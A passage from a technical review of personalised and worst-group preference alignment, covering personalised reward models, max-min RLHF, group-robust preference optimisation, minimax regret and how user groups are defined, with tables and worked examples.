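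The result is a serious problem for the idea that a few comparisons will improve the model for most people, but it is weaker evidence about outliers. If 2% of users each gained 10 points from personal weights, average accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the random variation between the experiment's runs.

Other results on PRISM are mixed. Lee and colleagues found a gain of 1.4 points over a pooled model for new participants, as the previous section reported. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that every personalised reward model they compared predicted fewer choices correctly (52.8–74.3%) than the pooled one (77.9%). In tests on simulated users in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), two reward models that combine several specialised networks became less accurate after adapting to 50 examples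 per user.

### Putting the comparisons in the prompt

Instead of using the weights, a developer could put the user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models trained this way use the information. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the prompt described a person with the opposite tastes. On average, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The examples had greatly improved accuracy during training, so the models were using them, but they seem to have relied on cues such as the topics a user had asked about.

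Wang and colleagues instead use each comparison to change a small part of the model directly. If k₊ and k₋ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, the update is

W_new = W_old + η v (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ,

where W is a weight matrix inside the model, η is a step size and v is a direction associated with high reward. A new response then moves towards v to the extent that it resembles the responses the user chose more than those they rejected. Swapping the labels reverses the update, so the model can no longer ignore them. This improved accuracy by up to 5.85 points over earlier methods. The update doesn't rely on a fixed list of reward functions, so it could in principle capture a new preference, provided that the model's internal representations distinguish the responses in question.

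### Borrowing from similar users

When a user has supplied very few comparisons, the system can supplement them with data from people who made similar choices. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) represents each user by a list of numbers. For a new user, it averages the lists of people who liked the same responses, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences better fit the new user's answers.

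In their experiments, each user supplied 8 or 16 comparisons, either exactly or on average. The 10,000 simulated users were divided evenly into two or four groups, so each user had thousands of others with the same tastes. An outlier, like a "grey sheep" in a recommender system, has no such group, but the method would still average the users it found.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that writes a description of the user and a set of scoring criteria before it scores a response. Because the criteria are in words, they could describe a preference that no training user had. The model writes several versions, averages their scores, and adds the average score from the histories of similar users. Together, these steps improved accuracy by about 3%. But the two averages count equally, so if an outlier's own criteria favour response A by two points and the similar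 users' criteria favour response B by three, the model picks B.

### Training a separate reward model

A reward model trained only on one person's comparisons doesn't need functions or prototypes shared with other users, but it does need a lot of data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that such a model needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy, while PRISM participants supplied about 18 on average.

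Dong and colleagues compared separate models with seven alternatives on the three datasets described in the previous section. The simulated users in PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, unlike real people. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly after training on the largest samples, which ranged from 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons. The figures for User 8, the minority user in PersonalLLM, come from a separate breakdown in which most methods had slightly lower average accuracy.

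| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% | 40% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% | 35% |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 72% | 61% | 50% | 36% |
| Language model shown three of the user's past choices | 51% | 49% | 48% | 60% |
| Variational preference learning | 74% | 64% | 62% | 35% |
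| Group Preference Optimization | 81% | 59% | 51% | 81% |
| Shared personalised model | 88% | 68% | 86% | 57% |
| Separate model for each user | 86% | 62% | 80% | 71% |

The shared personalised model learns a representation of each user and a reward model common to all users. It had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, but for User 8, a minority user, it was 14 points worse than a separate model. A developer choosing between the two by average accuracy would pick the one that serves User 8 worse.

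Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for each of the eight PersonalLLM users, which suggests posterior collapse. Group Preference Optimization did best for User 8, but its accuracy fell below 50% for two other users. On TL;DR, the only dataset with human judgments, separate models did slightly worse than a pooled model.

Dong and colleagues also tested adaptation to new PersonalLLM users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. The pooled model predicted 74% of these users' choices. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%, and training the pooled model further on the new user's data gave 71–73%. Group Preference Optimization, a meta-learning method, reached 83–85%, about the same as a separate model trained on the full data. During training, it learns from many users how to predict a new user's choices from a few examples.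 Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any* (2026), applies the same idea to reward models.

This is encouraging for users who can provide 30 comparisons, but the new users were not outliers. The pooled model already predicted 74% of their choices, compared with 35% of User 8's.

### Losing safety and reasoning

Training a reward model on one person's tastes can weaken its other abilities. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that was good at recognising safe and correct responses, trained it further on users' preferences, and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. They report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning.

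The detailed results suggest that the losses came largely from further training on these preferences, especially when they conflict with each other, rather than from personalisation. On P-SOUPS, training separate models lowered the safety score from 92% to 82% and the reasoning score from 84% to 77%, but a pooled model trained on the same dataset did worse, at 70% and 58%. On PersonalLLM, separate models scored 88% and 83%, and the pooled model 83% and 75%. On TL;DR, where the users mostly agreed, separate models lost nothing on either measure.

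Reward factorisation offers a possible safeguard. Barreto and colleagues note that developers could add functions for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. They could then keep the weights on those functions the same for everyone and adjust only the other weights for each user.

### From reward scores to text

A reward model that ranks responses correctly helps the user only if the system can use its scores to produce better text. Tuning a separate policy for each person takes a lot of compute, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the policy unchanged and steers its output during generation. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), adds a personalised reward to the log-probability of each, and picks the token with the highest total. This is difficult because the reward model has to score unfinished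 responses but was trained to compare complete ones.

Rezk and colleagues checked whether reward models with higher ranking accuracy also gave better guidance. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They first compared ranking accuracy with how often the combined score used in decoding favoured the response the user had chosen. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 on TL;DR and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM.

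They then tested the generated text itself, using a dataset they built from researchers' abstracts and titles. They compared each generated title with the one the researcher had written. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced titles with nearly identical word-overlap scores, 45.9 to 46.0 out of 100. Ranking accuracy and word overlap were slightly negatively correlated at every model size, with τ between −0.11 and −0.15. Putting relevant examples from the user in the policy's prompt worked better than any reward model, with a score of 48.9.

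Titles are short, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether somebody would like a response. The failure may also be specific to steering one token at a time. Barreto and colleagues instead generated up to 40 complete responses and used the reward model to select one, which avoids scoring unfinished text. Simulated users preferred responses selected with the personalised reward model to those selected with the pooled one, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. Rezk and colleagues consider this approach too slow for personalised text. Despite these caveats, their results are a good reason not to assume that better ranking accuracy benefits the user.

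### Tests with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, to make 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred personalised responses to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57–77%). Every personalised response was a revision of the ordinary one, so the extra editing may account for part of the gain.

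Participants varied widely around the average, with some choosing the personalised response almost every time and others close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their reward functions, learned from simulated users who differed on seven attributes, may have missed what the indifferent participants cared about. If so, these real users had preferences outside the span of those functions.

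Singh and colleagues trained the model itself to adapt to users. Their method, few-shot preference optimization, puts several of a user's preference comparisons in the prompt and trains the model to write responses that user would prefer. The training data contained over a million comparisons from simulated users. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to write the response. In simulations, adding this step raised the model's win rate over the original model from 82.6% to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% it reached when given the true description.

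They then tested the method on 50 people recruited online, evenly split across genders and continents. Participants preferred its responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on similar responses without personalisation 72% of the time.

This is better evidence than a gain in reward-model accuracy, because people judged the text. But the questions covered topics such as hobbies and travel, and Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values. They also regenerated training data when the simulated users disagreed too much, so that the model could apply what it learned from one user to another. This probably helps the average user, but it removes some of the simulated users most like outliers from the training data.

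### Offering a choice

Sometimes the system has too little information to adapt. Barreto and colleagues imagine a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time. Choosing at random in proportion to popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. If the system shows both responses, each user can take the one they prefer, and their choice gives the system another comparison. But users then have to read two responses, so this is only worthwhile when the responses differ in ways that matter.

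The reward factorisation of Lee and colleagues includes a number that could help decide when to offer a choice. For each pair of responses, the model computes how strongly each known type of user prefers A to B. It takes the average, μ, and the variance, s², across types, weighted by how closely the user matches each type. Its prediction is

P(user prefers A) = σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Suppose a user is an equal mixture of two types, one that prefers response A by three points and one that prefers response B by one. The average preference is one point in favor of A, which would normally give a 73% chance of choosing A. Accounting for the variance of 4 lowers this prediction to 65%. A system could show both responses whenever the variance is high.

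This rule works for people who fall between known types, but it can fail for outliers. If every known type prefers A by one point, the variance is zero, and the system would give A without asking, even to a user who wants B. For a flagged user, the system should rely on its record of wrong predictions and offer a choice even when the known types agree. At least one option should be a response that the pooled reward model would not have selected, because if it selects both, both will probably suit the majority.

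## Training for the worst-served group

Detecting an outlier user requires evidence about that person, and many people never provide enough. Worst-group training avoids the need for this evidence by changing how developers train the model.

The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied models that do well on average but fail on particular kinds of example. In one test, most photographs of waterbirds had water in the background and most photographs of land birds had land, so an ordinary classifier learned to rely on the background and often misclassified the few waterbirds photographed on land.

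Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, and a rare group barely affects that average. Group distributionally robust optimization, the method Sagawa and colleagues studied, divides the examples into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

Training for the worst-served group also protects against changes in the population. If no group's loss exceeds 0.5, the average loss cannot exceed 0.5 in any mixture of those groups. This is useful for AI assistants because the people who supply comparisons rarely match the people who use the product.

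The guarantee concerns performance on new examples, but training can only measure loss on the training data. A large network can fit that data almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The method then has nothing left to rebalance, even if the model still does badly on new examples from the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop a model from memorising its training data.

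### The max-min algorithm

Chakraborty and colleagues applied the same principle to RLHF. Each group g has its own reward function r_g, and the max-min objective is

maximise over policies π: min over groups g of (average r_g under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train one reward model per group, using only that group's comparisons. (If the groups are unknown, the algorithm first clusters annotators who make similar choices.)
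2. Let the current policy write responses to a set of prompts, and compute the average score from each reward model.
3. Find the group with the lowest average.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from π₀.
5. Go back to step 2.

The group with the lowest average reward can change from one round to the next. If updates for the minority push the majority's average below the minority's, the next update is for the majority. Training therefore tends to end with the lowest groups roughly level. But if one group's reward stays lowest even under the policy that suits it best, the algorithm keeps optimizing for that group alone.

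Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. On 50 prompts, it also judged how often each group would prefer the tuned model's responses to the original model's. The table gives these win rates in percent. The second group in each pair is the minority at 10:1.

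| Training | Expertise | Informativeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5 and 60.0 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 57.8 and 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 55.9 and 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 and 45.1 | 54.0 and 46.0 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

A single reward model trained at a 10:1 majority-to-minority ratio left every minority with a win rate below 50%, so these users would have been better off with the original model. Max-min training raised the minorities' win rates by 10 to 15 points, and the majorities did slightly better too.

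However, the description of the experiment suggests that the max-min model was trained on data with two groups of equal size. If so, the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison, and max-min's advantage for the second group shrinks to between 2 and 8 points. Averaged over the three pairs, balancing the data accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between the 10:1 and max-min results. With 50 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is good evidence that a skewed dataset harms the minority, but only weak evidence that max-min training improves on balancing the data alone.

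Ordinary RLHF had ignored the minority's preference for short reviews in the movie review task described in the first section. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

### When the minority is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The max-min policy served the minority worse as the minority's share shrank. The groups came close to parity only when that share reached about 20%, the same as in the original experiment.

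The problem is in the algorithm's first step, which trains each reward model on one group's comparisons alone. The error bound on the model's parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its bound is about ten times looser than for a model trained on all the data. Training then strongly optimizes the policy for an inaccurate reward model. This can harm the majority as well, because training puts a poor estimate of what the minority wants ahead of the majority's interests.

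Mukherjee and colleagues address this by learning a set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimating only a few weights for each group. This is the reward factorisation described in the previous section, applied to groups instead of individuals. The error bound then depends on the size of the whole dataset. In tests on sentiment, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, their method improved win rate by up to 20% over the original max-min algorithm, and the gains were clearest where the minority was small.

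The weights in this version cannot be negative and must add up to one, which limits the preferences the model can represent, as it does for individual users. The method therefore suits small groups that share many preferences with others, but may fail a group whose preferences are unlike anyone else's.

### Group-robust preference optimization

Max-min training needs a reward model for each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply worst-group training directly to comparisons. They take the loss from direct preference optimization, average it over each group's comparisons to get L_g(π), and minimise the largest of these averages:

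minimise over π: max over groups g of L_g(π).

An equivalent form gives each group a weight α_g, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one:

minimise over π: max over weights α of Σ α_g L_g(π).

The two have the same solution because the largest weighted sum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The weighted form is easier to train with, since the weights can shift gradually. With N comparisons in total and N_g from group g, each training step goes like this:

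1. Draw a comparison at random. It comes from group g with probability N_g/N.
2. Compute its loss and multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the policy on this comparison, multiplying the size of the update by α_g × N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g corrects for group size. A group with 5% of the data comes up once in twenty draws, but the factor multiplies the weight of each draw by twenty. On average, a group's weight grows with its loss, not with its share of the data.

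Suppose η is 1 and two groups start with equal weights and losses of 0.9 and 0.4. After one average step, the weights are 62% and 38%. After another step with the same losses, they are 73% and 27%. As the policy learns more from the first group, that group's loss should fall, and the weights stop moving apart once the losses are equal.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the best possible worst-group loss, and that quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on the remaining error. The proof requires a convex loss, which they get by tuning only the final layer of the model, so it doesn't cover the more common case of tuning the whole network.

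The method also adds the user's group to the prompt, as a number or a description. Someone therefore has to supply the group when the system is in use, which makes the method closer to personalisation than it first appears. Max-min training produces one policy that needs no group label.

A visible label also removes much of the conflict between groups, because a policy that can read it could give each group the responses it prefers. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, if the policy can represent any behaviour, maximising the lowest group reward leads to the same policy as maximising the average. Giving the worst-served group extra weight can still help in practice, because data are limited and a real model may fit one group better at another's expense.

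### Tests on simulated and survey data

Ramesh and colleagues first tested their method on 300 comparisons from two artificial groups. The groups differed in size, in how hard their preferences were to learn, or in both. In all three cases, the method had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary training. They also compared it with importance sampling, which weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Importance sampling came closest to matching their method when the groups differed only in size. It had no effect when the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn. A developer who corrects only for group size will therefore miss some badly served groups.

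They then trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, the most popular answer was the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one. They used a variant of direct preference optimization with a squared loss, which is less likely to push probabilities to extremes. Over five runs, the group-robust version had lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the ordinary version, and it narrowed the gap between countries.

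The second and fifth groups gained the most weight. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had supplied the most data. Both had low accuracy before preference training, so the cause was probably something in the underlying model rather than a shortage of comparisons.

This experiment used real opinions, but nobody judged any text the model had written. It also took the most popular answer in each country as that country's preference, which leaves out the people there who disagree. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage over ordinary training when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. They expect that improving results for the worst-served group will often worsen the average or the results for the best-served group.

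### Trading the worst case against the average

To limit that cost, Ramesh and colleagues propose a second objective with a trade-off parameter χ between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − χ) × Σ μ_g L_g(π) + χ × max over g of L_g(π).

The μ_g are fixed weights, such as each group's share of users. Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training on that average, and setting it to 1 gives pure worst-group training. Each group's total weight is (1 − χ)μ_g + χα_g. If the majority is 80% of users, χ is 0.5, and all the adaptive weight is on the minority, the majority's total weight is 40% and the minority's is 60%. The majority keeps some influence as long as χ is below 1, however badly the minority is doing. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

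A small example shows how much depends on the objective. Suppose 80% of users belong to the majority, and a policy can give one of three responses or choose between them at random. A group's regret is the difference between what it gets and what it would get from the policy that suits it best.

| Policy | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
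| Always A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Always C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A one time in seven, otherwise C | 0.643 | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.543 | 0.257 |

A developer who maximises average reward chooses A. One who uses the max-min objective chooses C, which raises the minority's reward by 0.40 and lowers the majority's by 0.30. Because the majority is four times as large, the average falls by 0.16.

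The mixture in the last row is the minimax-regret choice. Under C, the majority's regret is 0.30, because A would give it 0.90, and the minority's is 0.20, because B would give it 0.80. Occasionally giving A instead of C evens out the two regrets. If p is the chance of giving A, the majority's regret is 0.30 − 0.30p and the minority's is 0.20 + 0.40p. They are equal at p = 1/7, where both are 0.257.

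The size of the majority does not affect the max-min or minimax-regret solution. Both would be the same if the minority made up 1% of users, although the average would then be further below its maximum. The choice that maximises the average does change with the majority's share, and it would also be C if that share were between 40% and 57%.

The best policy here changes abruptly as the trade-off parameter χ rises, although the formula suggests a smooth change. Applied to rewards, the objective would be to maximise (1 − χ) × average + χ × lowest. Each increase in p raises the average by 0.16p and lowers the minority's reward by 0.40p, so the best policy is always A when χ is below 2/7 and always C when it is above. No value of χ makes a mixture the only best policy. A penalty for drifting from π₀ would make the change more gradual, but a developer tuning χ should still expect sudden shifts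 in how much reward each group gets.

A guaranteed minimum offers finer control. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method of this kind, proposed by Latham and Moharrami, that maximises the population's reward subject to a minimum for each protected group. In the example, if the minority must get at least 0.50, the best policy gives A one time in four and C otherwise. The majority then gets 0.675, and the average is 0.64. The developer has to choose the minimum, but it is easier to understand than χ.

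### Training for minimax regret

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, turn minimax regret into a training procedure. They first tune a separate policy π_k for each type of user. The regret of type k under a shared policy π is

R_k(π) = (average r_k under π_k) − (average r_k under π).

They then look for the single policy that minimizes the largest regret across types, with a penalty for drifting from π₀. Negative regrets count as zero, so a type that does better than it would under its own policy cannot offset another type's loss.

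The procedure needs no separate reward models because, as the first section explained, each type's reward can be computed from its tuned policy. For type k, the reward is β log(π_k/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the regret, which is a difference between two averages over the same prompts.

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating a set of weights on the types, much as in group-robust preference optimization. All types start with equal weights, and the shared policy is tuned on a few batches of comparisons. Each annotator's comparisons count in proportion to the weights of the types that annotator probably belongs to. Training then computes each type's regret, R_k, sets the new weights in proportion to exp(η × R_k), and repeats.

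The result is one policy that needs no information about the user. Most of the work comes earlier, because the developer has to tune a complete policy for every type before starting on the shared one. Chidambaram and colleagues consider optimising the objective directly too demanding, because it would require generating text continuously and holding all of these policies in memory, so they use the alternating procedure as a less demanding approximation.

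An inaccurate π_k is also a problem, because the method uses it both as the standard for what the group could have had and to derive the group's reward function. A small group with little data is likely to have the least reliable policy, so this approach probably shares the weakness that Mukherjee and colleagues found in max-min training.

### Average and worst-group results side by side

A later paper, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), helps show the drawbacks of worst-group training by comparing it with two other ways of combining groups' rewards during reinforcement learning. Worst-group training uses the minimum reward across groups, and the second method uses the average. The third, which the paper proposes, keeps a running average h_g of each group's past reward and weights the group in proportion to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1). Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 would get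 weights of 27% and 73%, so the better-served group still influences training. Once the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method goes back to a plain average.

The experiments used three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and the same international survey data as Ramesh and colleagues. In one task, the model estimated what share of a group would choose each option. In the other, it ranked the options from most to least popular. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the model's output matches a prediction of the group's answers. Each cell in the table gives the average score over groups, then the worst-served group's score.

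| Task and model | Average reward | Minimum reward | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, Gemma-2-2B | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Distribution, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Distribution, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| Ranking, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| Ranking, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
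| Ranking, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |

Training on the minimum didn't reliably help the worst-served group. On the distribution task, it made almost no difference for two of the three models. It did help on the ranking task, but for Llama the worst group gained only 0.014 while the average fell by 0.075. Llama's worst group had scored 0.450 before reinforcement learning, which was higher than its score after training on the minimum.

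Adaptive weights gave the best average and the best worst-group score in all six rows. They were less consistently best on a second survey, which covered demographic groups in the United States. In ranking, Llama's worst group scored slightly higher with the minimum than with adaptive weights (0.294 against 0.285), but the average across groups was much lower (0.434 against 0.499). On the distribution task, the smallest model had a higher average with the minimum (0.823 against 0.780).

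Srewa and colleagues suggest that training on the minimum reward does poorly because it discards useful information in the other groups' rewards, and because learning can stall once the worst-served group improves. This seems plausible, since groups share many preferences and training on one group's rewards can help another. Their results support giving extra weight to badly served groups over training only on the worst-served one.

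The average in this experiment counts every country equally, whereas ordinary RLHF counts every comparison equally. The baseline therefore already protected small groups, and worst-group training would probably look better against a baseline trained mostly on a majority's data. The experiment also measures how well small models predict survey answers, which provides little evidence about whether people would like a large assistant's responses.

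Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They then measured distortion for six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups based on age and coffee expertise. A group's distortion is the reward it would get from its best fixed policy divided by the reward it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that policy, and higher numbers are worse.

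In a test on coffee choices, a standard method that learns one policy for everyone had a worst-group distortion of 1.28, while choosing at random had 1.12 (lower is better). Training on the whole population raised average reward but left several groups worse off than random choice would have. The design gave random choice some advantage, because both the trained policies and the ideal ones had to stay fairly close to it. In a parallel test with AI-generated ratings of six answers to a science question, two of which were wrong, random choice did far worse than the standard method, at 1.74 against 1.36.

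Brodkey and colleagues' own method had distortions of 1.08 and 1.07 in the two tests. It maintains a policy for each group, mixes the policies of all the groups a person belongs to, and adjusts them after each comparison. It therefore needs information about a user's groups when the system is in use. The figures indicate how much can be gained from that information, but they aren't evidence that a single policy could do as well.

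### Can we tell which group has least?

Worst-group methods that maximise reward have to identify which group's reward is lowest, but comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences in reward, so adding any number to all of a group's rewards for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices.

The added number can change which policy is best under the max-min objective. In the example above, suppose the minority's rewards were 0.5 higher, at 0.7 for A, 1.3 for B and 1.1 for C. Nobody's choices would change, but the majority would now have the lower reward under C. The max-min policy would then give A five times in seven instead of never. On the original scale, the minority's reward would fall from 0.60 to 0.31.

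The scale of the rewards is uncertain too. If one group picks A over B more consistently than another, the formula gives that group a larger reward gap. The group may care more about the difference, or it may have answered more carefully. Without more information, there is no way to tell which.

Completely consistent answers don't solve the problem. Someone who always picks the better response will do so whether it is slightly better or vastly better, so their choices reveal an order and nothing about strength. Brodkey and colleagues give a formula for how much this matters. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses A over B with probability σ(b × (reward of A − reward of B)), where a higher b means more consistent choices. With one comparison per person and unlimited data, the best distortion that any method can guarantee is

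(b/2) × (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1).

This is 1.08 when b is 1 and 2.07 when b is 4. When b is 4, a group might get less than half of what its best policy would provide, even though its members' answers are much less noisy. This is a worst case, and a group whose members share a favourite response can do much better.

### Ways to make groups comparable

One response is to restrict the form of the reward function. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same fixed features, with no constant that differs between groups. They note that this makes comparisons across groups well defined, but it does so by convention. The features come from a language model's final layer, and there is no particular reason a value of zero there should mean the same level of satisfaction for everyone.

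They also prove that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferred distribution over responses has the highest entropy, meaning that it is spread most evenly. Such a group may find most responses about equally good, or its members may have answered inconsistently. Either way, max-min training could mostly optimize for people who have little to gain from it.

Regret avoids the problem of the unknown constant. Adding 0.5 to all of the minority's rewards raises its reward equally under its best policy and the shared policy, so its regret doesn't change. But regret still depends on the scale of the rewards. If the minority's rewards in the example were twice as large, its regret under C would be 0.40, and the majority's would be 0.30. The minimax-regret policy would then mix C with B instead of with A. A group could therefore shift the policy in its favor just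 by answering more consistently.

Average reward shares minimax regret's weakness of being sensitive to scale, since doubling one group's rewards doubles that group's influence. As with minimax regret, adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change which policy is selected, because it raises the average for every policy equally. So minimax regret needs no more information about how groups compare than averaging does, whereas the max-min objective also needs a common zero point. This is a strong reason to prefer regret when no such point exists.

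Group-robust preference optimization uses loss instead of reward. Loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, in the same units for every group, and the unknown constant cancels. But some loss is unavoidable. The model's loss on people who choose at random between two responses is at least log 2, or 0.69. For people who choose the same response 90% of the time, it could be as low as 0.33.

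Suppose the first group's loss is 0.69, which is as low as it can go, and the second's is 0.60. Reducing the second group's loss to 0.33 wouldn't improve the objective, which depends only on the largest loss. As Brodkey and colleagues point out, controlling the largest loss doesn't control how far each group's loss is from the lowest it could achieve. Subtracting that lowest achievable loss from each group's loss would correct for this, but a developer would first have to estimate it, for example by training a separate model for the group or asking its members to repeat some comparisons.

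A developer could also rescale each group's rewards so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. This sets both the constant and the scale, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, which isn't true in the Pell Grant example from the first section.

Training algorithms can also normalise rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization does this within each "group", meaning a set of responses, not people. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a limitation when reward distributions differ between users, and proposes a modification that treats their preferences more equally. A developer who has put user groups' rewards on a common scale should therefore check that the optimiser preserves it.

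Direct ratings provide more information than comparisons, because a person can rate every available response as poor. Brodkey and colleagues measured reward this way in the coffee study. Ratings are still comparable only if people use the scale the same way, and even one person may use it inconsistently, as did the annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. A developer can test whether the choice of measure matters by ranking the groups by reward, by regret and by loss above the achievable minimum. If the same group comes last each time, the choice matters little for deciding whom to help. If the rankings differ, the developer should find out whether the group is badly served or just hard to predict before giving it more weight.

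## Where the groups come from, and who falls outside them

Worst-group training protects only the groups a developer gives it. If nobody has defined a person's group, that person counts only as part of some larger group, whose average may look fine. Developers can record people's traits, infer groups from their choices, or skip groups and focus on the examples with the highest loss, but each approach misses different people.

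### Recorded labels

The simplest way to group users is by a label such as country, age or gender. Labels are easy to check, and they work even for someone who has made only one comparison. Their main weakness is that a group's average can hide poor results for people with a particular combination of labels.

Suppose a population splits equally into young city dwellers, old city dwellers, young villagers and old villagers. The young city dwellers and old villagers like the assistant's answers 90% of the time, while the other two groups like them 50% of the time. The average is then 70% for young people, old people, city dwellers and villagers. Worst-group training that labels people by age and location separately has no gap to correct, although half the population is badly served.

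A developer could treat every combination of labels as a group, but many groups would then have too little data. As Brodkey and colleagues point out, K yes-or-no labels can produce up to 2^K combinations. Ten labels would split the 3,369 people in their coffee study into as many as 1,024 combinations, with about three people in each. Their method lets groups overlap, so one person's comparison counts towards every group that person belongs to. The method's error bound grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it also depends on each group's size. It is about ten times looser for a combination that covers 1% of users than for the whole population.

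Labels also cover only the differences somebody thought to record. Brodkey and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the ratings to look for groups whose tastes differed from the average, then used their judgment to choose the coffee groups. A taste unrelated to any survey question would not have produced a group.

Privacy protection can make worst-group training less effective for small groups. A common technique, differentially private training, limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise to hide whether a particular example was in the data. But worst-group training has to give each example from a small group more influence. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, reduce this conflict for classifiers by sampling the badly served group more often and adjusting the limit to match.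 They got higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering average accuracy. But they warn that larger groups can still overwhelm an extremely small one, and their privacy guarantee doesn't hide which group a person belongs to.

### Clusters learned from choices

If there are no labels, or the labels don't match people's tastes, a developer can group annotators who make similar choices. The usual algorithm is expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and retraining a model for each group.

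Chidambaram and colleagues use a version that lets a person belong partly to several types. Suppose there are two types, which currently make up 80% and 20% of users, and each has its own policy. A user has made four choices. The policy for type 1 gave those choices probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, and the policy for type 2 gave them 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5. One round goes like this:

1. Multiply the probabilities for each type. This gives 0.036 for type 1 and 0.168 for type 2.
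2. Multiply each result by the type's share of users, which gives 0.0288 and 0.0336.
3. Rescale the two numbers so that they add up to one. The user is 46% type 1 and 54% type 2.
4. After doing this for every user, retrain both policies. This user's comparisons count with a weight of 0.46 for type 1's policy and 0.54 for type 2's.
5. Set each type's share to its average membership across all users, and begin the next round.

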